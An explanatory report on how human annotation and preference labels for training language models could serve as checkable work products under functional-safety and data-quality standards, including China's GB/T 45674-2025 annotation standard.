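# Human annotation and preference data as verifiable lifecycle artifacts

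## What are work products, and what are human labels for?

In human annotation, people write, rate or compare texts to produce data for training AI models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on this work. A model first learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. It then learns from annotators' examples and judgements to answer questions usefully and avoid harmful answers. Developers can store and count the annotators' data, and give it to someone else to inspect.

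Functional safety is a discipline that deals with machines whose malfunction could injure people. Its practitioners want more evidence than a finished machine that seems to work, so each step of development must produce a *work product*, which is a document, dataset or record that others can check. Several parts of annotation could be work products, including the written instructions for annotators (the *labelling guideline*), the records of annotators' training, and the labels themselves. How well they fit the definition depends on what engineers mean by checking and on what a label does once model training begins.

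### The safety lifecycle and its records

The discipline's reference text is IEC 61508, a series of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, to prevent a rupture. Engineers assign such a function one of four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A SIL 1 function must cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 4 function by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. The valve is a SIL 2 function with a target factor of 150.

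A valve can fail because a part wears out, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. It can also fail because somebody wrote down the wrong pressure or made an error in the control software. These failures are *systematic*, meaning that the fault is in every copy of the system from the start. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) acknowledges in its general part that engineers generally cannot estimate the probability of such failures. The standard addresses them with a *safety lifecycle*, an ordered series of phases from the first concept through hazard analysis, safety requirements, design, installation and operation to decommissioning.

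The early phases matter a good deal. The IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, traced 44% to the specification and 15% to design and implementation. If annotation is at all similar, the labelling guideline needs at least as much scrutiny as the labelling.

For every completed phase, IEC requires enough documentation for people to carry out the later phases and check the work. The requirement concerns information, whatever its physical form, so a table of labels could in principle be part of that documentation. In practice engineers want more than the content itself. Eclipse S-CORE, an automotive software project, requires each work product to have a title, an author, an approver, a unique revision identifier, a change history and a status. Engineers use these details for *configuration management*,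 which means controlling changes and tracking which versions of different items belong together. An engineer who finds a fault in revision 7 of a program must be able to find out which tests ran on that revision and which machines contain it.

*Traceability* links the items. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) outlines the chain under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers identify a hazard, derive a safety goal from it, refine the goal into requirements for the system and then for particular hardware and software, and tie each goal to evidence such as test results or expert opinion. The resulting argument that the system is safe is called a *safety case*. Engineers can also use the links to find requirements that trace back to no hazard, which may be superfluous, and hazards that have no requirement, which are gaps.

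*Verification* means confirming that each phase's outputs meet the requirements for that phase. *Validation* means confirming that the finished system meets the requirements for its intended use. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from the British industry group The 61508 Association, makes clear that both can succeed while the requirements are wrong. Under IEC 61508, a functional safety assessment examines whether the requirements are complete and sufficient; in wider engineering usage, validation also covers that question. An audit has a narrower aim, which is to establish whether people followed suitable procedures, and the auditor does not judge whether the system is safe.

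Because all of this depends on people, IEC 61508 includes competence requirements for everyone with a part in the lifecycle. In its *Competence Guidelines*, The 61508 Association stresses that competence must fit the specific duties a person performs and that employers must keep reassessing it. In its guide to assessments, the association observes that people who work beyond their experience often do not know what they are missing. That warning also applies to anyone who hires general annotators to judge medical answers.

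The 2010 edition is still the published one. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. In that draft, IEC (2026) sets out more detailed requirements on competence and minimum levels of independence for the people who do the checking. The draft also clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within its scope, though rules for datasets are mostly in other standards. In any case, a general-purpose chatbot is not a safety device such as a pressure valve, so a developer who applies these methods to chatbot training is borrowing a way of working and does not earn a safety integrity level (SIL) by doing so.

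### Process evidence and product evidence

*Process evidence* is a record of how people made something, such as plans, reviews, training certificates, and change logs. *Product evidence* comes from testing or examining the thing itself. It is easy to get for the valve, since an engineer can raise the pressure and time the opening.

Reliability is harder to demonstrate for software. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) estimates that statistical testing before release can demonstrate failure rates of about one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hours. The target for the most critical aircraft software is one failure in a billion flying hours, and the paper cites an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years. The writers of safety standards therefore turned to process evidence. They prescribed development methods, with more rigorous methods for software that required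 higher integrity.

Habli and colleagues are sceptical that a good process yields a good product. They cite a 2001 review by the safety engineer John McDermid, who found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. *On Software Certification* notes that regulators test baby walkers against a standard for baby walkers, but certify pacemakers against generic standards for how people develop software.

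Process evidence still has a role in this account, but a smaller one. A rigorous process gives grounds for trusting its outputs, such as test results. Somebody must then argue from those results to the behaviour that matters for safety. Habli and colleagues, who use *assurance* to mean the level of confidence one can justify, complain that prescriptive standards leave this argument out.

Labelling records don't fit neatly into the distinction between products and process evidence. A batch of labels is the product of the annotation step, and a reviewer can test it by having other people judge a sample again. But the batch is also process evidence for the finished model, because it is a record of how the developer made the model. A model may therefore give dangerous advice even if the labels it was trained on pass every test.

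### How human labels enter a language model

Suppose a developer orders a batch of 10,000 comparisons. Each has a prompt, two answers from a model, and an annotator's judgement of which answer is better. In one item, a user asks whether two medicines can be combined. Answer A is confident but wrong, while answer B is longer, cautious and right.

Developers commonly start with another kind of human work, the *demonstration*. An annotator writes a good answer to the question about the medicines, or edits a poor one, and supervised training then makes the model more likely to produce each successive word of that answer. A pharmacist can read a demonstration and correct it, because its whole content is visible in the text. But writing a good answer takes time, and choosing between two existing answers is usually quicker. People can also often recognise a quality that they could not define.

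The recorded choice is a *preference label*. The main method for using such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks into four steps:

1. Annotators rank different answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several annotators judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority vote.
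3. The developer fits a *reward model* to the results, a model that can give any answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula, after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

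Here rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If they are equal, the probability that an annotator prefers A is one half. If B scores two points above A, rA − rB is −2, and the formula gives a probability of 0.12 that an annotator prefers A and 0.88 that they prefer B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

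Suppose the annotator of the medicines item was in a hurry and chose A by mistake. Under the standard way of fitting, a label pushes on the gap between the two scores with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. The mistaken label has a strength of 0.88 and a correct one would have had 0.12, so the error pushes a reward model that already ranks the answers correctly about seven times as hard as the correct label would have. One such label among 10,000 does little harm, but a habit of favouring confident answers does a lot of harm if many annotators share it or it is built into the guideline. Such a habit is a systematic failure in the sense that worries safety engineers.

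The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to both changes nothing, so a single score does not measure how safe an answer is. A plain preference label also does not record how severe a problem is. The medicines item counts as much as an item in which one answer merely contains a clumsy sentence. Engineers who analyse hazards, by contrast, estimate how bad the consequences of each hazard would be before they decide how much protection it needs.

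Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). As Coyne notes, DPO omits the third and fourth steps and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. The Bradley-Terry formula still applies, but the scores come from the language model. To score an answer, the developer divides the probability that the model in training gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it, takes the logarithm of this ratio, and multiplies by a constant. Training on a label that favours A raises A's ratio relative to B's.

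The training method affects what a reviewer can inspect. RLHF produces a separate reward model, so a reviewer with access can give it the medicines item and see which answer scores higher. With DPO, a reviewer needs both versions of the language model to work out the implied scores. In that case, the labels are the most direct record of what the developer rewarded, whether they come from people or, as is now common for part of the work, from another model.

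### Three conditions for a checkable work product

IEC 61508 defines verification, in the wording that The 61508 Association quotes, as "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence that the requirements have been fulfilled". For a work product to be checkable in this sense, three things have to be in place:

- a stated requirement that the work product must meet;
- a kept record, so that everyone examines the same version;
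- a check that someone else can repeat with the same result.

When two engineers disagree about whether source code meets its requirement, they generally have a way to settle the matter. The requirement for the valve's control program is explicit (2.6 bar, 2 seconds). Programmers keep every revision, with its author and date, so a second engineer can run the same test on the same revision and should get the same result. The code may still be unsafe, because a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. And if 2.6 bar was the wrong figure, the program will pass and the vessel may still burst.

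For a preference label, the requirement has to come from the labelling guideline. If its only instruction is to choose the better answer, an annotator who picks A because it is clear and direct has broken no rule, even if A contains a factual error about health. If the guideline also includes a rule that such errors outweigh style and length, the same choice is a violation that a reviewer can name. Many guidelines presumably fall between these extremes, with firm rules for some items and judgement for the rest.

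Keeping a record is technically easy. Each of the 10,000 rows can hold the prompt, both full answers in the order the annotator saw them, the choice, a code for the annotator, the date and the version of the guideline. Developers lose information mostly through their decisions about what to keep. A developer who stores only the majority vote on each item can no longer tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one. Coyne surveyed how developers select and instruct annotators, validate their labels and combine them, and found that technical reports often justify these choices only in part or not at all.

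A developer can trace a hazard to the annotation data. Starting from a hazard, such as a user taking a harmful combination of medicines, the developer can derive a requirement for the model's answers, write a matching guideline clause, and list the items in the batch to which the clause applies. Training makes the link from the data to the model's answers harder to trace. A programmer can usually point to the lines of code that open a valve, but thousands of labels jointly shape every score that a reward model gives, so nobody can point to the label behind a particular answer.

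The label differs from the code in how far its checks can be repeated. A short program can repeatedly confirm that every row in the batch names a guideline version and that each annotator passed the required test before starting work. But a second annotator who looks at the same pair to check whether the choice was right supplies a second judgement, not a second run of the same test. The medicines item is a favourable case, since a pharmacist can look up the combination in a reference work and another pharmacist should find the same entry. No such reference exists for an item in which two accurate answers differ only in warmth or caution. Developers often measure how far annotators agree instead, but agreement is weaker support than a lookup because two hurried annotators can both choose A.

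## What do standards for machine learning ask of labelled data?

Standards bodies and safety researchers have written several documents that apply safety engineering methods to machine learning data. Most were written with road scenes or medical scans in mind. Their rules for organising and recording labelling work suit preference labels fairly well, but those for deciding whether a label is correct are much harder to apply.

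### Where data enters the lifecycle

In an IEC 61508 project, engineers write what they know about a hazard into the safety requirements, and programmers write code to meet them. The lifecycle has no separate phase for producing training data. In machine learning, data partly replaces both steps, because it brings expert knowledge into the system and shapes behaviour that a programmer would otherwise have coded.

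The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC filled this gap in 2023 with a joint standard, ISO/IEC 5338. India's identical edition is the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The standard reuses or adapts processes from two general standards for systems and software, and adds some of its own. In *knowledge acquisition*, one of the added processes, a project team decides what knowledge of its subject it needs, gathers it from publications, data or experts, stores it and makes it traceable. In *AI data engineering*, another added process, the team obtains data, labels it, analyses its quality, documents its origin and prepares it for training.

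For the question about combining two medicines, knowledge acquisition might produce a list of dangerous combinations confirmed by a pharmacist, and data engineering would produce the labelled comparisons. If the developer skips the list, annotators have to supply that knowledge themselves, one item at a time.

ISO/IEC 5338 treats labelling as giving each case its desired output, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture. Demonstrations fit this definition easily, since the written answer is the desired output. Preference labels fit less directly, because the case has to be read as a prompt with two answers and the desired output as the choice between them.

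In ISO's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Read this way, the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards requires a project to label data in line with its organisation's policies, and recommends that labellers be competent in the subject and trained on the labelling tool. It uses "can" for reviewing and correcting the results, depending on the risk of the application, and for tight control of the work, as a possible safeguard against bias and noise where labels depend on personal judgement. A developer who judged the risk to be low could probably conform to all this without anyone reviewing the labels.

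The standard is more useful on *data lineage*, the record of where data came from and what happened to it. With good lineage, a developer can trace an error back to its cause and forward to every product version it affected. If an annotator misread the guideline for two weeks, the developer should be able to find that annotator's rows and every model trained on them.

For safety-critical systems, ISO/IEC 5338 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It sets no requirements, but a three-part series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to include them. One part is for requirements, and the others are for guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements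 part as a project in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, voting and comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft can still change a good deal before publication. Even when complete, the series will concern preference labels only if the model they train performs a safety function, helps to develop one, or controls equipment that needs guarding, and most chatbots do none of these things.

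### Controls on the labelling work

ISO/IEC 5338 has three paragraphs on labelling, while a companion standard on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259-4, has a whole clause. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) explains this by saying that companies now sell labelling services and tools, and that the market is mature enough for providers and users to benefit from common standards.

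The clause follows a labelling job from start to finish. For the batch of 10,000 comparisons, the *labelling specification* would be the guideline, and *participant roles* would separate the annotators from the people who check their work. The developer would choose a tool or platform, then set up and assign the tasks, keeping track of which annotator judged which item. *Process control* would take place during the work, *result checking* would follow, and *revision* would deal with the labels that failed. The steps are the same for photographs and chatbot answers, and each can leave a record that an outsider could ask for.

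ISO/IEC uses the safety engineers' term when it lists "data quality work products" among the possible outcomes of a data quality process. Examples are measurement results, failure reports and records of the organisation's improvements. Another possible outcome is formal approval to use the data in a project, which gives someone the chance to refuse. The list of abbreviations contains "acceptance quality limit", a term from factory inspection, where a buyer accepts or rejects a whole batch based on the errors in a sample. The principles include protecting the health and well-being of annotators, some of whom spend their days reading harmful text.

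ISO/IEC defines data quality as the extent to which data meet the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. If those requirements are as loose as "choose the better answer", the process controls will still produce a full set of records, but these will show only that people competently followed a vague instruction.

Official guidance for users of these standards is sensible, but it also leaves each developer to decide how many errors are too many. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) helps projects decide what to check at each stage, including annotation, and who is responsible. Its principles include fitness for purpose and accepting that errors will occur. For high-risk uses, it calls for particular care over provenance, bias and auditability.

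Deciding where preference labels belong in ISO/IEC 5259-4 takes some interpretation. The scope connects labelling with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that have a desired output. Reinforcement learning has a separate clause, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" suggests that preference labels belong there. But the headings of that clause cover data requirements, planning, acquisition, preparation, provisioning and decommissioning, and the only specific activity under preparation is *data recording*. That fits a robot that learns by acting and recording what happens, but not obviously a person who compares two answers.

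Preference data fits better under the labelling clause than under the reinforcement learning clause. When a developer trains a reward model, each pair of answers is an input and the annotator's choice is the desired output, so this step is supervised learning. Reinforcement learning starts afterwards, and its clause could cover the prompts, the model's answers and their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use reinforcement learning, so only the labelling clause could apply.

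A developer who follows the clause will still have to work out what good practice means for comparisons. The terms ISO/IEC defines for this standard include "bounding box" (a rectangle around an object), "segmentation" and "key-point", which come from work with images and don't concern a choice between two texts. China has since issued a national standard for annotation in generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, and European bodies are drafting a dataset standard, prEN 18284.

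### From a hazard to a label

Neither of these ISO/IEC standards starts from a hazard. Car makers needed one that did, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI in vehicles. It gives the dataset a lifecycle of its own. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, explain the phases from the point of view of engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm:

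- **Requirements:** engineers derive what the dataset must contain from the safety requirements for the AI system and the conditions in which it will operate.
- **Design:** they plan how to collect or generate the data, and which details to store with each item.
- **Implementation:** they collect, prepare and label the data.
- **Verification:** they check the dataset against its requirements.
- **Validation:** they assess whether it serves its intended use in realistic situations.
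- **Maintenance:** they monitor and update it as conditions change.

Safety analysis accompanies the first three phases. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists four work products that the developer must produce: a description of the dataset lifecycle, evidence for the outputs of its phases, evidence for the safety analyses, and a specification of the dataset requirements. The dataset requirements must also be traceable to the safety requirements for the AI system.

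Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, shows how this traceability works for a car that has to recognise stop signs:

1. A safety analysis sets the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers take account of the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance. They conclude that the component must detect a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
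3. They turn this and two related requirements into a target for the model: a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how reliably the model finds signs with how accurately it places them.
4. They derive requirements for the data. One is that every bounding box must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.
5. They train the staff before labelling starts, particularly on partly hidden signs, and check a random sample of the finished boxes.

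If a box cuts off the hidden corner of a sign, the label is wrong, and a reviewer can name the requirement it breaks and the hazard behind that requirement. A developer could link the medicines item to a requirement and a hazard in the same way, but the numbers would be less reliable. Engineers can estimate how many stop signs a car passes in 1,000 miles, whereas a chatbot developer would have to estimate how often people ask about dangerous combinations and act on the answer, and then decide what share of wrong answers is tolerable.

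Some dataset requirements are easy to verify. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the training and validation sets must contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. The same test would work on preference labels, but it only checks that annotations exist, so a dataset would pass even if all its annotations were wrong.

Another of their requirements allows the dataset to include pedestrians who are up to 70% hidden from view, so a value of 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails. Abbaspour and colleagues add that a recorded value of 70.0% also fails if the annotator determined it incorrectly. To detect such an error, a reviewer needs another way to find out how much of the pedestrian is hidden, such as measuring again by an agreed method. No such method exists for preference labels that depend on warmth or tone.

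Safety analysis is easier to transfer because it can start before there are any labels. One method Abbaspour and colleagues discuss is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. Applied to a labelling guideline, "no" might reveal that there is no rule for pairs in which both answers are dangerous, "less" that there are too few medical items, and "wrong" that a rule rewards confident answers. The team can find such gaps without knowing the correct label for any pair. Abbaspour and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a lot of work and relies on experts' judgement, but it can find systematic faults in the guideline that checks on individual labels can miss.

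The specification does not guarantee that a developer who completes the lifecycle will have a safe system. In its introduction, ISO accepts that AI applications vary too widely, and change too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Instead, each project has to build its own argument that its system is safe. This partly answers the complaint by Habli and colleagues that prescriptive standards leave out the argument from evidence to safety. It also means that dataset work products are only as convincing as the argument they support.

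### Evidence that a label is accurate

A method for building such an argument came from the University of York before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe the evidence that a developer should produce at each stage, from the safety requirements to the deployed model. For the data stage, the main documents are:

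- **Data requirements**, which cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
- **A justification report**, which explains why data that meet these requirements are sufficient to make a safe model possible.
- **A data generation log**, which records the decisions that people made as they collected, processed and added to the data.
- **Validation results**, which show whether the datasets meet the requirements and justify any discrepancies.

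The justification report is the document a chatbot developer is least likely to have. A labelling guideline tells annotators what to do, but it does not usually explain why labels made this way would lead to a model that avoids a particular hazard. Without that explanation, a reviewer can check only whether annotators followed the guideline.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence for the accuracy of labels, which a developer can combine. All three are available for preference labels, but they support weaker conclusions about those labels.

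*Analysis of the process* looks at how people produced the labels. For example, the developer of a system that detects bush fires from satellite images could ensure that at least three users agreed on each label. Whether there was a fire is a matter of fact, so agreement between people who looked separately makes a mistake less likely. Agreement can be weaker evidence for preference labels, because three annotators who prefer the same chatbot answer may all be responding to its confident tone.

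*Expert checks of subsets* use a few highly qualified people to test the work of many. In the example, a clinician reviews a random sample of artificially altered MRI scans to see whether they are still credible. A pharmacist could do the same for medical items in a preference dataset, but it is less clear who would be the expert on tone, or on how much caution is too much. Developers often give this role to their own staff, who can say what the company wants but have no special knowledge of what is right.

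*Diversity of sources* protects against systematic errors. An earthquake detector should use several sensors in several places, so that a faulty one can be noticed when its readings drift from the others. A developer can likewise recruit annotators with different backgrounds. But while sensors that disagree about the same tremor can't all be right, annotators from two countries who disagree about whether an answer is polite may both be reporting their own norms correctly. The developer then has to choose which norms the labels should follow.

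How annotators settle disagreements can matter as much as who they are. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and others in which three retinal specialists labelled eye scans. The researchers first used the majority vote as the label. When they switched to *adjudication*, in which the same specialists settled each disputed case, the same machine learning model made 30% fewer errors. This is good evidence that a safety case should cover the labelling procedure. However, each label in this task had a medical fact behind it, and a similar gain would be harder to define for judgements of style.

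In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues also write that "it is not possible to claim that the data alone can guarantee" that the model will meet its safety requirements. The developer can argue only that the data make it possible to build such a model, and must then test the model itself. ISO/IEC 5338 illustrates why with a model that was trained to recognise wolves from labelled photographs. It performed well, but every wolf picture came from winter, and the model had learned to detect snow. The labels could all have been correct, in which case checking them alone would not have revealed the problem.

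AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning before deployment, especially classification. Hawkins and colleagues think the guidance may also help with reinforcement learning, particularly on safety requirements and data management. That is a reasonable hope for preference data, since the weaknesses have more to do with what counts as an accurate label than with the documents required.

### Which document holds the requirement

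In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues at Google (2021) argue that datasets are infrastructure on which other work depends, and that developers should treat them as "guilty until proven innocent". They propose five documents, similar to those from safety engineering but modelled on ones that software engineers already write. A *requirements specification* states who needs the data, for what, and which properties it should have. A *design document* explains how the project will meet those requirements and what compromises it has made. An *implementation diary* records why people made particular decisions during the work. A *testing report* gives the case for or against using the dataset, and a *maintenance plan* covers how the owners will find and correct errors.

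Hutchinson and colleagues place annotator guidelines in the implementation stage, alongside labelling platforms. This placement is useful because the guideline serves as the requirement for annotators, but for the developer it is one attempt to put an earlier requirement into practice, and that attempt can fail. Suppose the requirements specification calls for a model that never recommends a harmful combination of medicines, while the guideline tells annotators to prefer complete and direct answers. Annotators could follow the guideline perfectly and still produce data that work against the specification. A reviewer can discover this conflict only if both documents exist.

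Each document should also have a named owner. Tests should ideally give a plain pass or fail, and Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that difficulty in getting one may be a sign of unclear requirements. With preference labels, a better guideline removes some of the difficulties, but others remain because reasonable people want different things from an answer, and a clearer rule would only settle whose preference counts.

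Most of these texts rely on a *ground truth*, a fact that exists independently of the annotator and that the label is supposed to record. For example, a pedestrian is in the road whether or not the annotator draws a box. Hawkins and colleagues recognise harder cases, such as medical prognosis, where a label may need a consensus of opinion. They ask the developer to create, document and follow a process that makes the labelling consistent. A developer of preference data can follow such a process too, but consistent labels may still be inaccurate, and for some items a label can only be accurate relative to somebody's judgement.

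The table below compares the main documents of a labelling project with their nearest relatives in safety engineering.

| Labelling document | Safety work product it most resembles | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling guideline | Dataset requirements specification | "Box the whole sign" means much the same to everyone. "Choose the more helpful answer" leaves annotators to work out the requirement for themselves. |
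| Annotator qualification record | Competence record | An employer can test knowledge of medicines against known answers. A pass says little about how the annotator will weigh warmth against caution. |
| Agreement report | Verification report | Verification compares a product with its requirement. Agreement compares annotators with one another, so an error that they share goes unnoticed. |
| Check log, with the sampled items and the verdicts | Inspection record | A reviewer who overturns a label may have found an error or may simply hold a different opinion, and the entry can look the same in both cases. |
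| Change record for guidelines and labels | Change history under configuration management | The record can be just as complete. The effect of a change is harder to establish, because the developer must retrain the model to see it and can rarely trace a difference to one label. |

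## How does China's annotation standard make preference labels checkable?

The Chinese standard GB/T 45674-2025, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), explicitly covers preference labels, which have no obvious place in ISO/IEC 5259-4. It took effect on 1 November 2025. It defines preference annotation as work in which annotators score or rank either different answers to the same prompt or a good and a bad example answer. It classifies demonstrations separately, as fine-tuning annotation.

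The standard covers the labelling guideline, the annotators, the checks on their work and a method for assessing whether an organisation conforms. The available English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is of the April 2024 draft. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text when it published the translation. The draft and the final text differ on several points that affect how much an assessor can learn.

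### What the guideline must contain

Every annotation guideline must state the goal of the work, the data format, the labelling method and the quality indicators. It must cover both labelling and review, explain with examples how to recognise a wrong label, and describe how to check the results. The task description must also meet a clause of GB/T 42755-2023, a more general standard. That standard covers the framework process for labelling machine learning data, according to Code of China's English version, *Artificial intelligence* (2023).

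SAC requires separate guidelines for two kinds of label. *Functional* (capability) labels train a model to carry out tasks, and their guideline must lead annotators to produce data that are true, accurate, objective and varied. *Safety* labels train a model to give safer answers, and their guideline must focus on the main risks and show how to answer a risky prompt.

Capability and safety items differ in purpose, so the developer has some choice. The question about combining two medicines could be a capability item if the aim is better medical answers, or a safety item if the aim is to prevent poisoning. The choice matters because the preferred answer in a safety comparison must not contain any safety risk. A companion standard, GB/T 45654-2025, translated in its final form in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 such risks. They include danger to a person's physical or mental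 health and, for services such as medical information, content that grossly contradicts common scientific knowledge.

This rule makes part of a preference label easier to check, because a reviewer can establish that answer A recommends a dangerous combination without deciding which answer is better overall. The rule also means that if both answers are dangerous, neither can be preferred, so an annotator can't choose the less harmful one.

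The standard's worked examples include checkable reasons for preferring one answer to another. In one, a user about to visit Beijing asks for an introduction to the city. The preferred answer describes its history and sights, while the rejected one advises the user to go to Nanjing instead. A note cites the clause requiring answers to be useful, which the rejected answer breaks. In another example, the rejected answer gives steps for building a perpetual motion machine, and the note cites the risk of contradicting science. A second reviewer could look up either clause and decide whether it applies.

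The draft's Beijing example was harder to judge. In CSET's translation, the rejected answer was a short, friendly and accurate description of the city, without a note explaining why it was worse. Annotators probably see many pairs like that. SAC lists five qualities of a good answer (accuracy, usefulness, timeliness, logic and readability) but does not rank them, so if one answer is more useful and the other is easier to read, two annotators can follow the standard and choose differently.

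SAC counts a distinctive style with personalised language as a defect unless the task calls for it. A reviewer can therefore cite a rule when objecting to a chatty answer, though the rule is not evidence that impersonal answers are better for users.

### The annotators and their records

Before annotators start work, the organisation must train and then examine them. The examination covers the relevant law, the guideline, the labelling tools, the ability to judge risks, and data security. The organisation keeps a record and lets only those who pass start work, but SAC does not set a pass mark.

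Annotators must repeat their training and examination periodically and whenever the guideline changes significantly. The final version added the second requirement, which closes a gap. If a developer adds a rule that a medical error outweighs good style, an exam passed the month before is no evidence that an annotator understands the new rule.

The standard divides annotators into four roles:

- **Executors** write or rank the answers.
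- **Reviewers** check the executors' work.
- **Arbitrators** make the final decision when executors disagree or somebody disputes a label.
- **Supervisors** spot-check the work of people in the other roles and deal with security risks.

The final standard bars anyone from being both executor and reviewer in the same task. The draft was stricter and barred anyone from holding more than one role. Under the final text, a reviewer could also arbitrate a dispute about their own review.

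Arbitrators must record their decisions. A label they reject goes back for relabelling or is dropped. However, the standard does not require an organisation to give the same item to two executors. If only one executor labels each comparison, there may be few disagreements to arbitrate, even on items where a second person would have chosen differently.

The rules for corrections are more detailed. Suppose an executor prefers the wrong answer about the medicines and a reviewer notices. The organisation must record the original and corrected labels, who made each one and when. Someone must then check the correction. With these details, an outsider can reconstruct what happened to the label.

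An outsider may not be able to tell why a label was changed, because the required details do not include the guideline version or the clause that the original label broke. The organisation must also record the problems its checks find. A careful reviewer could give the reason there, but "wrong choice" would probably satisfy the requirement too. Citing a clause, as the standard's own examples do, would take little effort and help distinguish errors from differences of opinion.

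### The numbers for a batch of 10,000 comparisons

Chinese standards, like ISO's, separate requirements (应) from recommendations (宜). The table applies the standard's four main rules to the batch of 10,000 comparisons. The last two rows assume that the developer includes just enough safety comparisons to reach the recommended share.

| Rule | Force | Effect on the batch | What an assessor must find |
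|---|---|---|---|
| At least 200 safety items for each risk | Recommendation | 6,200 items for 31 risks | Coverage of the main risks, with no minimum number |
| Safety items make up at least 3% of the dataset | Recommendation | 300 items | No minimum share, although the assessor looks at the figure |
| At least one reviewer approves every safety item | Requirement | 300 approvals | At least one reviewer has reviewed each item |
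| The batch is void if more than 5% of safety items fail | Requirement | Void at 16 failures | The organisation voided any batch over the limit |

If each item counts towards only one risk, following the first recommendation takes 6,200 safety items. The second recommendation, a 3% share, increases that number only in datasets of more than about 207,000 items. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, following the first would make 62% of them safety items. A developer could ignore both recommendations and still conform to the standard.

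The draft recommended a share of 30% of fine-tuning data, ten times the final figure. The final text doesn't explain the reduction, and neither version gives evidence for its figure. A lower share may be just as safe, since a few hundred well-chosen comparisons may teach a model more than thousands of repetitive ones.

Read literally, the standard would void the whole batch, including the 9,700 capability comparisons, if 16 of the 300 safety comparisons failed. That gives developers a reason to keep safety items in separate batches. SAC does not explain why it chose 5%, and the threshold's statistical value depends on how many items people check and how they choose them.

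The rule for capability items is stricter in one respect. The organisation must spot-check every batch by hand, and a single item with illegal or harmful content voids the batch. Inaccurate content only has to be relabelled. But the spot check has no minimum size, so reading 20 of the 9,700 items would satisfy this requirement. The checkers must not have worked on the batch, and they may start with automated checks as long as people then sample the results.

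### How an assessor reaches a verdict

The assessment has four parts: the labelling platform, the guideline, the annotators and the checks on their work. For each part, SAC lists what the assessor should inspect and what they should find. The verdict is "conforms" if they find everything on the list and "does not conform" otherwise.

The assessor mostly reads documents and platform logs. They check the guideline for ten things, such as quality indicators and examples of wrong labels. To assess the annotators, they compare training materials, examination records, task lists and arbitration records with the logs. They can then catch an organisation that claims to separate its roles but let the same account label and review an item.

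The assessor checks some things more directly, such as by carrying out typical operations on the platform to see whether the logs record them correctly. They also have to check whether preferred answers in safety comparisons contain risks, which means reading at least some of the data. SAC does not specify how many items to read or what to do if the assessor and the original reviewer disagree.

The draft contained two stronger tests that are missing from the final version. According to CSET's translation of the draft, assessors would have questioned randomly chosen annotators about the guideline. They would also have sampled the labelled data and calculated a pass rate. The draft set no minimum pass rate, but people could still have compared the rates of different organisations.

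GB/T 45654-2025 also relies on documents to check annotation, but it adds tests of the model. According to CSET's translation, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

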